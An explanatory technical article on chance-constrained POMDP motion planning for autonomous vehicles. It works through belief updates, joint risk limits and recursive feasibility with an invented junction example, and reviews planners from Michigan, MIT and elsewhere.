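# Planning for autonomous vehicles with probabilistic safety constraints, hidden information and constant replanning

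## Driving as a decision problem with hidden information

The motion planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. Other software estimates the scene from camera, radar and laser scanner readings and predicts how it will develop. The planner works from that estimate and sends a trajectory to the controllers for steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers call the vehicle being controlled the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users.

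The planner cannot observe some of the facts that determine whether a trajectory is safe. Radar measures the position and speed of an oncoming car, but not whether its driver means to give way, and a parked van blocks the view of anyone standing behind it. A fact about the scene that the ego vehicle cannot measure directly is called a hidden state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) lists the intentions of other road users and occlusion by buildings and vehicles among the main sources of uncertainty in driving.

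One family of planners assigns probabilities to hidden states. Such a planner accepts a plan only if the chance of entering an unsafe state over the next few seconds is at or below a fixed limit, and it makes a new plan after every step. The underlying methods are older than self-driving cars. Karl Johan Åström described the model of decisions under imperfect information in 1965, and chemical plants and oil refineries have used constant replanning since the 1980s.

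### A junction with two kinds of driver

The junction in this example is an invented illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The ego vehicle waits to cross while another car approaches. The other driver is either yielding or aggressive, and before any evidence comes in each possibility has probability 0.5. In each time step of waiting, the ego vehicle sees the other car brake with probability 0.8 if the driver is yielding and 0.1 if the driver is aggressive. Crossing takes three steps. In each of them the chance of a collision is 0.1% against a yielding driver and 5% against an aggressive one. The planner may cross only if the chance of a collision at any point in the crossing is at most 1%. (For a real car that would be far too lax: a vehicle that used the whole allowance every time would crash about once in a hundred crossings.)

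The standard model for such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there. A POMDP has these parts:

- States: everything that matters to the outcome. Here that means where the two cars are, how fast they move, and the other driver's type, which is hidden.
- Actions: wait or cross.
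- Transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s, a)$: how likely each next state $s'$ is after action $a$ in state $s$. The collision chances belong here.
- Observations: braking or no braking.
- Observation probabilities, $P(o \mid s', a)$: how likely each observation $o$ is in the new state. These are the 0.8 and the 0.1.
- Reward, $R(s, a)$: a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, for example a gain for progress and a loss for delay.

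The model also includes starting probabilities and a planning horizon, the number of steps $N$ that a plan covers. A solution is a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on everything the vehicle has seen and done so far. The best policy yields the most reward on average.

Models for real traffic have the same parts but are larger. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the carmaker Li Auto. Its state includes the position, speed, heading and shape of every road user in the scene. The hidden part is the path each road user is about to take, and a separate prediction model supplies the probability of each possible path. The ego vehicle has nine actions, which combine three candidate routes, such as staying in lane or changing lanes, with a sideways shift of −1, 0 or +1 metre. Each action lasts 2 seconds, and a plan covers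 8 seconds. Hidden states can also describe things other than intentions. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) uses the example of a car nearing an intersection that must work out the colour of the traffic light from camera images and whether an ambulance is present from sound.

### Updating the belief

Since the planner cannot look up the true state, it works with a belief: a probability for every possible state, given everything observed and done so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

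$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\eta}$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, which gives the predicted probability of each state before the new observation is taken into account. The factor in front of the sum weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by $\eta$, the total of all the numerators, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the next decision, so the planner doesn't need to store the history.

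At the junction, the other driver's type does not change while the ego vehicle waits, so the belief update only has to weight each type by the probability of the observed behavior. Yielding drivers brake in 80% of steps and aggressive ones in 10%. If the other car brakes once, the weights are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for yielding and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for aggressive, so the belief that the driver is yielding rises from 0.5 to 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.889. If it brakes again, the weights are 0.8 × 0.889 and 0.1 × 0.111, and the belief rises to 0.985. If the car had instead kept its speed in the first step, the belief would have fallen to 0.182, because yielding drivers fail to brake in only 20% of steps and aggressive ones in 90%.

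The update to 0.985 assumes that the two sightings are independent given the driver's type. If the steps are a tenth of a second apart and the second "sighting" is the same press of the brake pedal, it adds almost no evidence, and the belief should stay near 0.889.

### Four ways to express safety

Besides a belief, the planner needs a rule for how much danger to accept. Designers commonly write this rule in one of four ways, which behave quite differently. All four start from a safe set $C$, the states that count as safe, such as those in which two vehicles are at least a given distance apart.

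The simplest approach leaves safety inside the reward, as a penalty for collisions. Jin and colleagues use a reward that trades safety against efficiency and comfort, with safety dominant. The size of the penalty relative to the other rewards determines how much collision risk the ego vehicle accepts. If reaching the far side of the junction is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a collision is worth −100, the vehicle crosses whenever the risk is below 1%. If crossing is worth 2 because the passenger is in a hurry, it crosses whenever the risk is below 2%.

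Tuning the penalty does not always help. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020), a work on drones, cites an earlier result that no penalty may give the desired balance, so a planner can switch abruptly from too cautious to too risky. In an invented example with three plans, waiting earns 0 at no risk, creeping forward earns 4 at a risk of 0.9%, and going at once earns 10 at a risk of 2%. Going at once scores highest if the collision penalty is below 500, and waiting scores highest if it is above 500. No penalty makes creeping forward score highest, although it is the best plan if the risk must stay under 1%.

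A limit on expected cost takes safety out of the reward and gives it a budget of its own:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

Here $c$ is the safety cost of one step and $d$ is the budget. The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the average cost. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 0.01. A plan that is unsafe for one step in 1% of cases fits the budget, and so does a plan that is unsafe for ten steps in 0.1% of cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a plan can meet an expected budget without any guarantee for individual trajectories.

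A chance constraint limits the probability of leaving the safe set:

$$P(s_t \notin C \ \text{for some } t \le N) \le \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the risk limit, 1% at the junction. Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, call the probability on the left the execution risk. A POMDP with such a limit is a chance-constrained POMDP. A limit on an expected cost, such as the expected number of unsafe steps, can also enforce the risk limit. Any violation includes at least one unsafe step, so a plan that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.01 also keeps the probability of a violation at or below 1%. The converse is false because a violation can last many steps, so the expected number can exceed 0.01 even when the probability of a violation is within 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable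 expected-cost limit can imply the chance constraint, though the two are not equivalent.

The main advantage of a chance constraint is that it is easy to understand. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) note in *ConstrainedZero* that industries such as aviation often state their requirements as a target failure probability, which a designer can enter directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, want the operator or a policymaker to set this probability. The constraint does not guarantee that any single trip will be safe, since a plan with a 1% risk can still end in a collision.

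A worst-case constraint does not use probabilities. It requires the vehicle to stay in the safe set for every disturbance and every behaviour of others that the stated assumptions allow. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that includes minimum safe distances between vehicles, as an example from driving. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes safety filters that check a trajectory after planning, using worst-case assumptions about other road users, and replace it with a fallback if it fails. A related method uses a fail-safe trajectory, a backup path to a safe state that remains safe under the same kind of assumptions.

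A worst-case planner accepts no chance of collision, so it would never cross in front of the other car at the junction. Even a yielding driver leaves a 0.1% chance of collision per step, and seeing the car brake more times would not change this. Worst-case methods therefore have to rule out some behaviour in advance, and their guarantee covers only what remains. In *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument for using probabilities. When uncertainty has no bound, as with bell-curve noise, no planner can guarantee that a constraint on the state always holds, so they limit the probability of a violation instead.

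### What "hard" means when the constraint is a probability

The literature uses "hard" in two senses, which causes some confusion. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) ranks safety in three levels. The highest is the hard constraint, which the system satisfies at all times with certainty. Chance constraints are second. The lowest level contains penalties and expected-cost limits, which only encourage safety. In this scheme, a chance constraint is hard only if it requires a 100% probability of staying safe.

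Huang and colleagues also speak of hard constraints on safety. Theirs limit a probability, which is what "probabilistic hard constraint" means. The outcome of a plan remains uncertain, but the limit is fixed. Under a 1% limit, the planner rejects a plan with a 1.1% risk, however much time the plan would save. If the planner only penalized risk, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty for any risk.

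A strict risk limit can leave the planner with no action to choose. Moss and colleagues had this problem with their own search method, so they let it adjust the limit during planning. The search can then continue, but the designer's limit becomes a target instead of a hard constraint. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving. It accepts softer ones for preferences and for recoverable errors, such as driving slightly too fast. The review adds that hard constraints need accurate models and lead to more caution than the risk limit requires.

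### One step or the whole horizon

A risk limit is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. Suppose a planner allows a 1% risk of leaving the safe set at each of ten steps. If the risks are independent, the probability of leaving it at least once can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A joint chance constraint limits this combined probability over the whole planning horizon.

Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, point to earlier controllers that required, say, 99% safety at each time point of the predicted trajectory. Those controllers did not ensure 99% safety over the whole trajectory.

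Joint risk is harder to compute, because it depends on how the steps hang together. If the ten failures always happen in the same unlucky runs, the joint risk is only 1%. If they never coincide, it is 10%. A common way out is Boole's inequality, which holds in every case:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le \sum_{t} P(\text{failure at step } t)$$

A planner that must keep the joint risk below 1% can give each of ten steps an allowance of 0.1% and check each step separately. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) calls this division a risk allocation and requires only that the allowances add up to no more than the joint limit. A planner can therefore divide the risk unequally and assign most of it to the one difficult moment of a manoeuvre.

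Adding up the risks of individual steps makes a controller conservative. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) attributes this to double counting, because the sum counts every step spent outside the safe set, although a trajectory that has failed once cannot fail again. Moss and colleagues use a less conservative formula, combining a current risk $p$ and a later risk $p'$ as $p + (1-p)p'$, which counts the later risk only if nothing has gone wrong yet. This formula assumes that the two failures are independent.

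Hidden states violate the assumption that steps are independent. At the junction, with the belief at 0.5, the risk in the first step of crossing is 2.55%. Adding that risk over three steps gives 7.65%, and the formula for independent steps gives 7.46%. The full crossing carries a 0.30% risk against a yielding driver and 14.26% against an aggressive one, and weighting these by the belief gives the exact figure, 7.28%. The independent formula overestimates the risk because completing the first step safely is weak evidence that the driver is yielding. The gap is small in this example but grows when the outcome depends almost entirely on one hidden fact.

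| Sightings of braking | Belief that the driver is yielding | Risk in the first step of crossing | Risk over the whole crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.55% | 7.28% |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.64% | 1.85% |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.18% | 0.51% |

With a 1% limit on each step, the ego vehicle would cross after one sighting, at nearly twice the intended risk, whereas with a 1% joint limit it waits for a second sighting. The belief has to reach about 0.95 before crossing becomes acceptable.

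These figures are all only as accurate as the model. Suppose aggressive drivers brake in 30% of steps rather than the 10% the model assumes, perhaps because many slow down to make a turn. Two sightings then justify a belief of 0.877, and the true risk of crossing is 2.0%, but the planner would still compute a risk of 0.51% and cross.

### Planning, acting and planning again

Solving a chance-constrained POMDP for a whole drive is out of the question. Huang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the computing time exploding as the problem grows. Planners therefore look only a short way ahead and repeat the work, in a loop called receding-horizon control or model predictive control:

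1. Update the belief with the latest observation.
2. Find the best plan for the next $N$ steps among those that meet the risk limit.
3. Carry out the first action of that plan and discard the rest.
4. Observe the result and return to the start.

Many planners save further effort by searching only for open-loop plans, which are fixed sequences of actions that do not depend on later observations. Conditional plans, which branch on what the vehicle observes, are far more numerous. With nine actions and four steps, as in the planner of Jin and colleagues, there are 6,561 fixed sequences. If each action could lead to just two different observations, there would be about 200 trillion conditional plans.

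The drawback of a fixed sequence is that it cannot make the crossing depend on whether the other car brakes. At the start, with the belief at 0.5, every sequence that includes a crossing therefore carries the same 7.28% collision risk, no matter how long the vehicle waits first. The planner rejects them all and waits. After two sightings, it plans again from a belief of 0.985, and crossing is acceptable. A conditional plan could have included this crossing from the start by waiting two steps, then crossing if the car braked in both and continuing to wait otherwise. Calculated from the initial belief, that plan's collision risk is 0.17%.

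The planner by Jin and colleagues falls between the two. It samples possible futures from the belief and assumes that all uncertainty vanishes after the first action, so it can search the futures separately and in parallel, within milliseconds. Lauri and colleagues caution that this approximation works poorly when success depends on gathering information, because a planner that assumes full knowledge after one step places no value on actions that would reveal more. Edging forward to see past a van is one such action.

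Lauri and colleagues report that planning a fixed sequence of actions and revising it after each observation performs at least as well, on average, as carrying out the whole sequence without using the observations. This result concerns expected reward and does not carry over to safety, because the planner applies the risk limit to each plan separately, while the vehicle carries out only the first step of each. Having an acceptable plan now also does not ensure that there will be one a moment later. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and they have to design the planner to provide it.

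## The Michigan planner: a 99% safety requirement over three seconds

A planner from the University of Michigan follows the receding-horizon loop closely. Given its model, it computes the joint risk of a plan exactly, whereas many planners compute only an upper bound. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2018) presented the method at a control engineering conference in *Tractable Stochastic Predictive Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Li's doctoral thesis, *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads* (2021), describes it in full and applies it to driving.

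Planners that guard against every trajectory another car could take tend to be safe but slow. At a busy on-ramp, where merging depends on other drivers making room, such a planner may never move. Planners that treat other drivers' intentions as hidden states do better there, but the ones Li reviews only penalize collisions in the reward, so they don't guarantee a bound on the probability of a collision. Li's planner keeps the hidden states but replaces the penalty with a joint chance constraint, which requires at least a 99% probability of staying in the safe set throughout the next three seconds.

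### Cautious and aggressive drivers

The hidden state is the other driver's type. Li takes the types from level-k reasoning, a theory that economists developed in the 1990s to explain how people behave in experimental games. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the other players. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on.

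In Li's version for traffic, a level-0 driver treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles. This driver is extremely aggressive, in effect expecting everyone else to give way. A level-1 driver expects others to behave like this and so drives cautiously. A level-2 driver expects others to be cautious and takes advantage of it. Higher levels repeat the pattern, so Li keeps only level 1 as the cautious type and level 2 as the aggressive one.

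Neither type is fully predictable. A driver of level $k$ picks acceleration $a$ in traffic state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_k(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_k(s,a')}}$$

where $Q_k(s,a)$ is the total reward the driver expects over the next few steps after starting with $a$. Better choices are more probable, and no choice has probability zero. The formula has no separate setting for randomness, so the units of the reward determine how erratic the drivers are. At Li's intersection the reward is the car's progress in metres, and an acceleration that scores 5 higher than another is about 148 times as probable. A single glimpse of the other car can then move the belief a long way.

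In the driving examples, Li assumes that the ego vehicle measures all positions and speeds perfectly, although the method allows for sensor noise and blocked views. The belief is therefore a single number, the probability that the other driver is aggressive. It starts at 0.5, and the planner updates it by Bayes' rule after each step.

The model also assumes that the real driver behaves like one of the two types and does not switch between them during the encounter. Li describes an extension that allows switching. The method makes no allowance for a driver who resembles neither type, because it still assigns the two types probabilities that add up to 1.

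### The optimisation problem

At time $t$ the planner has a record $\xi_t$ of everything the vehicle has observed and done so far. It looks for the sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ that solves

$$\max \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{N-1} \lambda^\tau R(s_\tau, a_\tau, s_{\tau+1}) \,\Big|\, \xi_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(s_1 \in C, \dots, s_N \in C \mid \xi_t) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

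Here $s_\tau$ is the state $\tau$ steps from now, $C$ is the safe set, and the discount factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The driving examples use one-second steps, with $N = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Both the expected reward and the probability depend on the whole record, which the planner condenses into the current belief. So the same manoeuvre, with the cars in the same positions, can be unacceptable when the other car has just come into view but acceptable once its driver has shown some patience. Each new plan is allowed a new 1% risk, so the constraint does not cap the risk of a whole drive.

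The ego vehicle's plan is a fixed sequence, but the predicted behaviour of the other driver responds to it, because the probability of each acceleration depends on where both cars are at that step. The planner can therefore predict that a cautious driver will probably slow down if the ego vehicle pulls ahead. This lets it plan to merge into a gap that does not exist yet, which is what it needs to do at an on-ramp. However, the computed safety of the plan can then depend on the other driver braking as predicted.

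### Computing the probability of a violation

To check the constraint for a given plan, the planner needs the probability that the vehicle leaves the safe set at any of the $N$ steps. Li computes it with a short recursion. It starts from the current belief, treated as one unit of probability mass spread over the states, and from a running total of zero:

1. Move the mass one step forward with the transition probabilities for the planned action.
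2. Add up the mass that has landed outside the safe set, and add this sum to the running total.
3. Delete that mass.
4. Repeat with what is left until the horizon ends. The running total is the probability of a violation.

In symbols, if $m_\tau(s)$ is the mass on state $s$ after $\tau$ steps, with $m_0 = b_t$, then

$$\tilde m_{\tau+1}(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_\tau)\, m_\tau(s), \qquad p_{\tau+1} = p_\tau + \sum_{s' \notin C} \tilde m_{\tau+1}(s')$$

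and $m_{\tau+1}$ equals $\tilde m_{\tau+1}$ on the safe states and zero elsewhere.

Step 3 prevents the double counting that makes simple sums of step risks too high. The planner also does not scale the remaining probability back up to 1, because each later addition would then be the risk given that nothing had gone wrong so far, and the sum would again be too high.

The invented junction with the yielding and the aggressive driver (not one of Li's examples) shows the recursion at work. Before any sighting of braking, each type holds half of the mass. Every step of the crossing removes 0.1% of the yielding half and 5% of the aggressive half:

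| Step of the crossing | Mass removed, yielding driver | Mass removed, aggressive driver | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050% | 2.500% | 2.550% |
| 2 | 0.050% | 2.375% | 4.975% |
| 3 | 0.050% | 2.256% | 7.281% |

The recursion carries the two types separately, so it captures the link between the steps that the formula for independent failures misses.

Starting from the beliefs after one and two sightings of braking, the recursion gives the same 1.9% and 0.5% as before. Under a 1% limit, the vehicle therefore waits for the second sighting and then goes. This behaviour follows from the belief and the limit, so nobody has to program a rule about braking cars.

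Checking a given plan is much easier than finding the best one. Dynamic programming, the usual method for step-by-step decisions, finds the best action for every state at the last step and then works backwards. According to *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, this does not work under a joint chance constraint, because the constraint applies to all the steps together. A trajectory that has already left the safe set cannot add any further risk, so the current state alone does not determine the best action. Li's planner avoids the problem by evaluating whole sequences.

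### From single actions to action probabilities

The number of sequences grows quickly with the number of actions and steps. At Li's intersection, the vehicle chooses among accelerations of −2, 0 and +2 m/s², which gives 27 sequences over three steps, few enough to try them all. Nine actions over eight steps would give 43 million.

Li therefore relaxes the problem by assigning each step of the plan a set of action probabilities, such as 0.6 for accelerating and 0.4 for braking, instead of a single action. The recursion still works if its first step averages the transition probabilities over the actions. Expected reward and risk become smooth functions of the action probabilities, so ordinary optimisation software can improve a plan by small adjustments instead of comparing action sequences one by one.

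A relaxed plan would be of little use if no ordinary plan could match its safety. Li proves that one always can, and the proof shows how to find it. If all steps but one are kept fixed in a relaxed plan that meets the limit, the plan's risk is a weighted average of the risks that result from each single action at that step. Suppose accelerating would give a total risk of 1.4% and braking 0.2%. A plan that accelerates with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4 has a risk of 0.92%, just inside the 1% limit. An average is never lower than its smallest member, so replacing the mixture with the safest action, here braking, cannot raise the risk. After the planner has done this for every step in turn, only single actions are left and the plan still meets the limit. Conversely, an ordinary plan is a relaxed plan in which every probability is 0 or 1, so an acceptable relaxed plan exists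 exactly when an acceptable ordinary plan exists.

The recipe preserves safety but may reduce reward. In this example the vehicle brakes, although the mixture mostly accelerated. If the vehicle instead drew an action at random from the mixture, its risk would be 0.92% only on average, and six times out of ten it would set off on a plan with a risk of 1.4%, above the 1% limit.

The risk is linear in the probabilities of any one step, but across steps it contains products of them, so it need not be convex. Optimisation software can then stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, or fail to find an acceptable plan when one exists.

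### When no acceptable plan is left

The junction example also shows how a vehicle can run out of acceptable plans. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps observing the other car while crossing, the braking probabilities are the same as before, and stopping halfway is no safer than driving on. After seeing the other car brake twice, the ego vehicle sets off at a risk of 0.51%. The other car then holds its speed for two consecutive steps. The ego vehicle's belief that the other driver is yielding drops from 0.985 to 0.78, and the last step of the crossing alone now carries a risk of 1.19%. The ego vehicle is then in the middle of the junction, and every available plan exceeds the 1% limit.

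Recursive feasibility is the property that rules this out: if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. To secure it, Li adds a constraint on the first step of the plan. The pair of current belief and first action must belong to a special set, which Li defines in terms of itself. A pair belongs to the set if

- some continuation of the plan meets the risk limit over the horizon, and
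- after every observation that could follow the first action, the new belief again has at least one first action that puts it in the set.

Li proves that if the vehicle starts inside this set and always chooses a first action that keeps it there, it will have an acceptable plan at every later step with probability 1.

Because the definition refers to itself, it does not give a way to find the set, so Li computes the set by elimination. The algorithm starts with all pairs that meet the first condition, removes those that could lead out of the collection, and repeats this with the smaller collection. The collection shrinks towards the true set but may need infinitely many passes to reach it. If the computation stops early, the result is too large and still contains beliefs and actions from which the vehicle can run out of acceptable plans.

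The junction thresholds below leave aside, for now, the case in which a crash has already happened. The horizon constraint alone allows the vehicle to start crossing once the belief in a yielding driver reaches 0.950. One pass of the algorithm raises the threshold to 0.979, because an acceptable plan must remain if the other car fails to brake during the first step. A second pass raises it to 0.988, and further passes don't change it because the crossing has only three steps. Two sightings of braking produce a belief of 0.985. If the algorithm stopped after one pass, the vehicle would start crossing at that point and enter the situation described above. With the finished set, it waits for a third sighting.

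Taken literally, Li's definition is stricter than this. It requires an acceptable plan to remain after every observation that has any chance of occurring, including a crash. If a crash is final, no acceptable plan follows it, so a first action with any chance of a crash fails the test and the 1% allowance becomes zero. The safe sets in Li's driving examples are less strict, because they mostly require a minimum distance and a car that has come too close can move away again. The condition is still hard to meet there, since both driver types choose every acceleration with nonzero probability and an acceptable plan has to remain after each one.

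The set is also hard to compute for a real scene, because its space has one dimension for every state and every action. For the three simulations in the thesis, Li specifies only the 99% constraint over the horizon. The proof of recursive feasibility assumes the first-step constraint, so it does not cover the simulations as Li describes them.

### Three simulations

In each simulation, the ego vehicle meets one other vehicle, looks three one-second steps ahead and initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each driver type. Li runs every scenario once against a level-1 driver and once against a level-2 driver.

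In the first scenario, both cars are heading straight across a four-way intersection without traffic lights. In the safe set, their positions are at least 1.2 car lengths, or 6 metres, apart. Speeds in the plotted steps do not exceed 4 m/s, about 14 km/h. The ego vehicle goes first against the cautious driver and lets the aggressive one pass.

On the highway, the ego vehicle's goal is to overtake a slower car and return to the right-hand lane. The cars may drive side by side in different lanes, but in the same lane they must stay at least 1.6 car lengths (8 metres) apart. The cautious driver keeps a low speed as the ego vehicle cuts in, so the manoeuvre is short. With the aggressive driver, the ego vehicle has to drive faster and stay in the passing lane longer.

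The third scenario is a forced merge. The ego vehicle's lane is ending, another car is almost level with it in the next lane, and the merge has to happen within an 80-metre stretch. The ego vehicle accelerates and merges in front of the other car if its driver is cautious, and slows down to merge behind it if the driver is aggressive. Li includes the end of the lane as a constraint in the safe set, so missing the merge and coming too close to the other car are both violations, and both count towards the 1% allowed probability of violation.

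The thesis reports the average time that three optimisation programs needed to choose one action on a desktop computer:

| Scenario | States | fmincon | IPOPT | SLSQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 7,938 | 1.04 s | 0.18 s | 0.06 s |
| Overtaking | 2,448 | 1.69 s | 0.70 s | 0.29 s (8 of 230 attempts failed) |
| Merging | 15,876 | 1.87 s | 0.34 s | 0.75 s (23 of 250 attempts failed) |

Conventional POMDP solvers can take minutes to hours for problems of this size, so these times are a large improvement, but not every program meets the vehicle's needs. The vehicle needs a new action every second, and MATLAB's fmincon takes longer than that on average in all three scenarios. SLSQP is the fastest in two of them but fails in 9% of its attempts at the merge. A failure means that the vehicle has no new plan, not that it has collided, but failures are nine times as frequent as the violations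 that the risk limit allows. Only IPOPT stays below a second in all three scenarios with no failures listed.

The method scales badly. Li cites an earlier example with 26,325 states, for which fmincon took about 163 seconds per action. This was 87 times as long as for the merge, with only 1.7 times as many states, though the examples differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Adding vehicles increases the computation further because their states multiply. The figure of 7,938 equals 2 × 63 × 63, which fits two driver types and 63 combinations of position and speed for each car. On that reading, a third car with its own driver type would bring the total to about a million.

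The simulations show that the planner adapts to the driver it meets, but they do not test whether it satisfies the 99% requirement. Li describes six runs and gives no collision statistics. Even about 300 runs without a violation would barely support a claim that the violation rate is below 1%. Each simulated driver also follows one of the two models that the planner uses for its predictions, so one of the planner's models is always exactly right. Elsewhere in the thesis, Li tests an earlier level-k policy against drivers who follow a different model, based on right-of-way rules. The cars get through safely in the two runs shown, but that policy did not have the chance constraint.

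Real drivers are a harder test. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (2020), which studies hidden driver traits on freeways, notes that it is hard to guarantee that a model of human behaviour matches the world, and raises the question of how quickly performance degrades when it does not. In Li's planner, a wrong driver model distorts both the belief about the driver's type and the predicted response to the ego vehicle's next move.

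### Later planners

The same laboratory, working with an engineer from Ford, soon worked on scale and realism. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, dropped the grid of discrete states. Their planner chooses among 162 complete trajectories for the merging vehicle and predicts how up to three other cars will respond. Each car's hidden state is whether its driver acts as a leader, who intends to proceed, or a follower, who intends to yield. The planner treats each car's interaction with the merging vehicle separately, so the number of states does not multiply with each added car.

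The risk limit rises to 10%, over a horizon of four steps, and the risk calculation is cruder. For each role a car might have, the planner predicts a single trajectory, under which the plan is either safe or unsafe. The risk from one car is therefore the total probability of the roles in which the plan fails, and the planner adds these risks over all the cars. If three cars have probabilities of 4%, 3% and 2% of being leaders, the total risk is 9%, so the ego vehicle may choose a gap that would be unsafe if any one of them turned out to be a leader. Deviations from the predicted trajectories affect the belief but not the computed risk.

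Liu and colleagues tested the planner on recorded traffic from a US highway during the morning rush. They replaced the merging car in 198 recorded merges with their simulated vehicle. It merged 193 times, reached the end of the lane without merging four times and collided once. Computing an action took 0.26 seconds on average. One collision in 198 attempts is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%. The set-up adds further uncertainty because the recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the simulated vehicle does. A recorded car may drive on when its driver would have braked for the simulated vehicle, or slow down for the human driver that the vehicle replaced. The test therefore provides little evidence about the interaction that the planner was built to exploit.

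*Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2022) treats a driver's level of cooperation as an unknown parameter and estimates it during the drive from the car's past trajectory. The planner no longer has to assign every driver to one of two fixed types, but the estimate still depends on the form of the model.

Recursive feasibility has also remained a research topic. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (2024) includes a lane change in which the other driver either slows down to yield or accelerates, with a risk limit of 5%. The plan covers ten steps at first, then nine, then eight, until the manoeuvre ends. Because the end point is fixed, the rest of the old plan always covers the new horizon, and no unexamined step is added at the end. The crossing at the junction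 also has a fixed end, but a shrinking horizon would not be enough there because the problem comes from a change in the belief.

Li, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, prove recursive feasibility for a planner that combines a choice of manoeuvre with joint chance constraints. (This is a different Li, at Loughborough University.) The planner predicts several possible manoeuvres for each surrounding vehicle and discards those whose probability is below a threshold. The ego vehicle's plan must then be safe against all the remaining manoeuvres at once, with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, regardless of how likely each one is.

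At the junction, the same rule with a 5% threshold would change the plan abruptly. After one sighting of braking, the probability that the driver is aggressive is still 11%, so the plan would have to be safe against an aggressive driver, and the vehicle would wait. After two sightings, the probability is 1.5%, and the rule ignores that possibility. The computed risk of crossing is then 0.30%, while the true risk is 0.51%. The difference is harmless here, but a 5% threshold could also make the planner ignore a manoeuvre that has a 4% probability and is certain to end in a collision, and the plan would still pass a 1% limit.

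## The MIT planner: plans that branch on what other drivers do

Li's planner produces a fixed sequence of actions, and new observations affect the vehicle only when it replans. Brian Williams's group at MIT makes plans that branch on observations, so a plan can have the vehicle turn if the oncoming car slows down and wait if it keeps its speed. The group searches for these plans with RAO* (risk-bounded AO*), named after AO*, an older algorithm for searching trees that contain both choices and chance events. Santana and colleagues first tested RAO* on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents.

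No plan of this kind can cover every contingency. In Control Engineering's *Planning algorithms for automatic contingency planning*, Williams says that "if you generated plans for all possible contingencies, you'd go nuts". RAO* therefore uses the risk limit to identify early which branches are worth building.

### Execution risk in a tree of beliefs

RAO* searches a tree whose root is the current belief. Each belief has a branch for every action, and each action has a branch for every possible observation. Each observation leads to a new belief, computed with Bayes' rule. A conditional plan picks one action at every belief it can reach.

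The execution risk of a plan at a belief $b$ is the probability that the vehicle leaves the safe set at any point from there to the horizon. The planner computes it from the bottom of the tree upwards:

$$er(b) = r(b) + (1 - r(b)) \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, er(b_o)$$

Here $r(b)$ is the probability that the vehicle is already in an unsafe state, $a$ is the plan's action at $b$, and $b_o$ is the belief after observation $o$. The plan ends at the horizon, so $er(b) = r(b)$ there.

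The observation probabilities and later beliefs are conditional on no failure so far. Khonji, Jasour and Williams explain in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* that the vehicle could not have taken another action after a failure, so reaching a later belief implies that all the earlier states were safe. The formula $p + (1-p)p'$ looks like the one for independent failures, but it is exact even when failures are dependent, because the later beliefs account for the vehicle having survived each earlier step.

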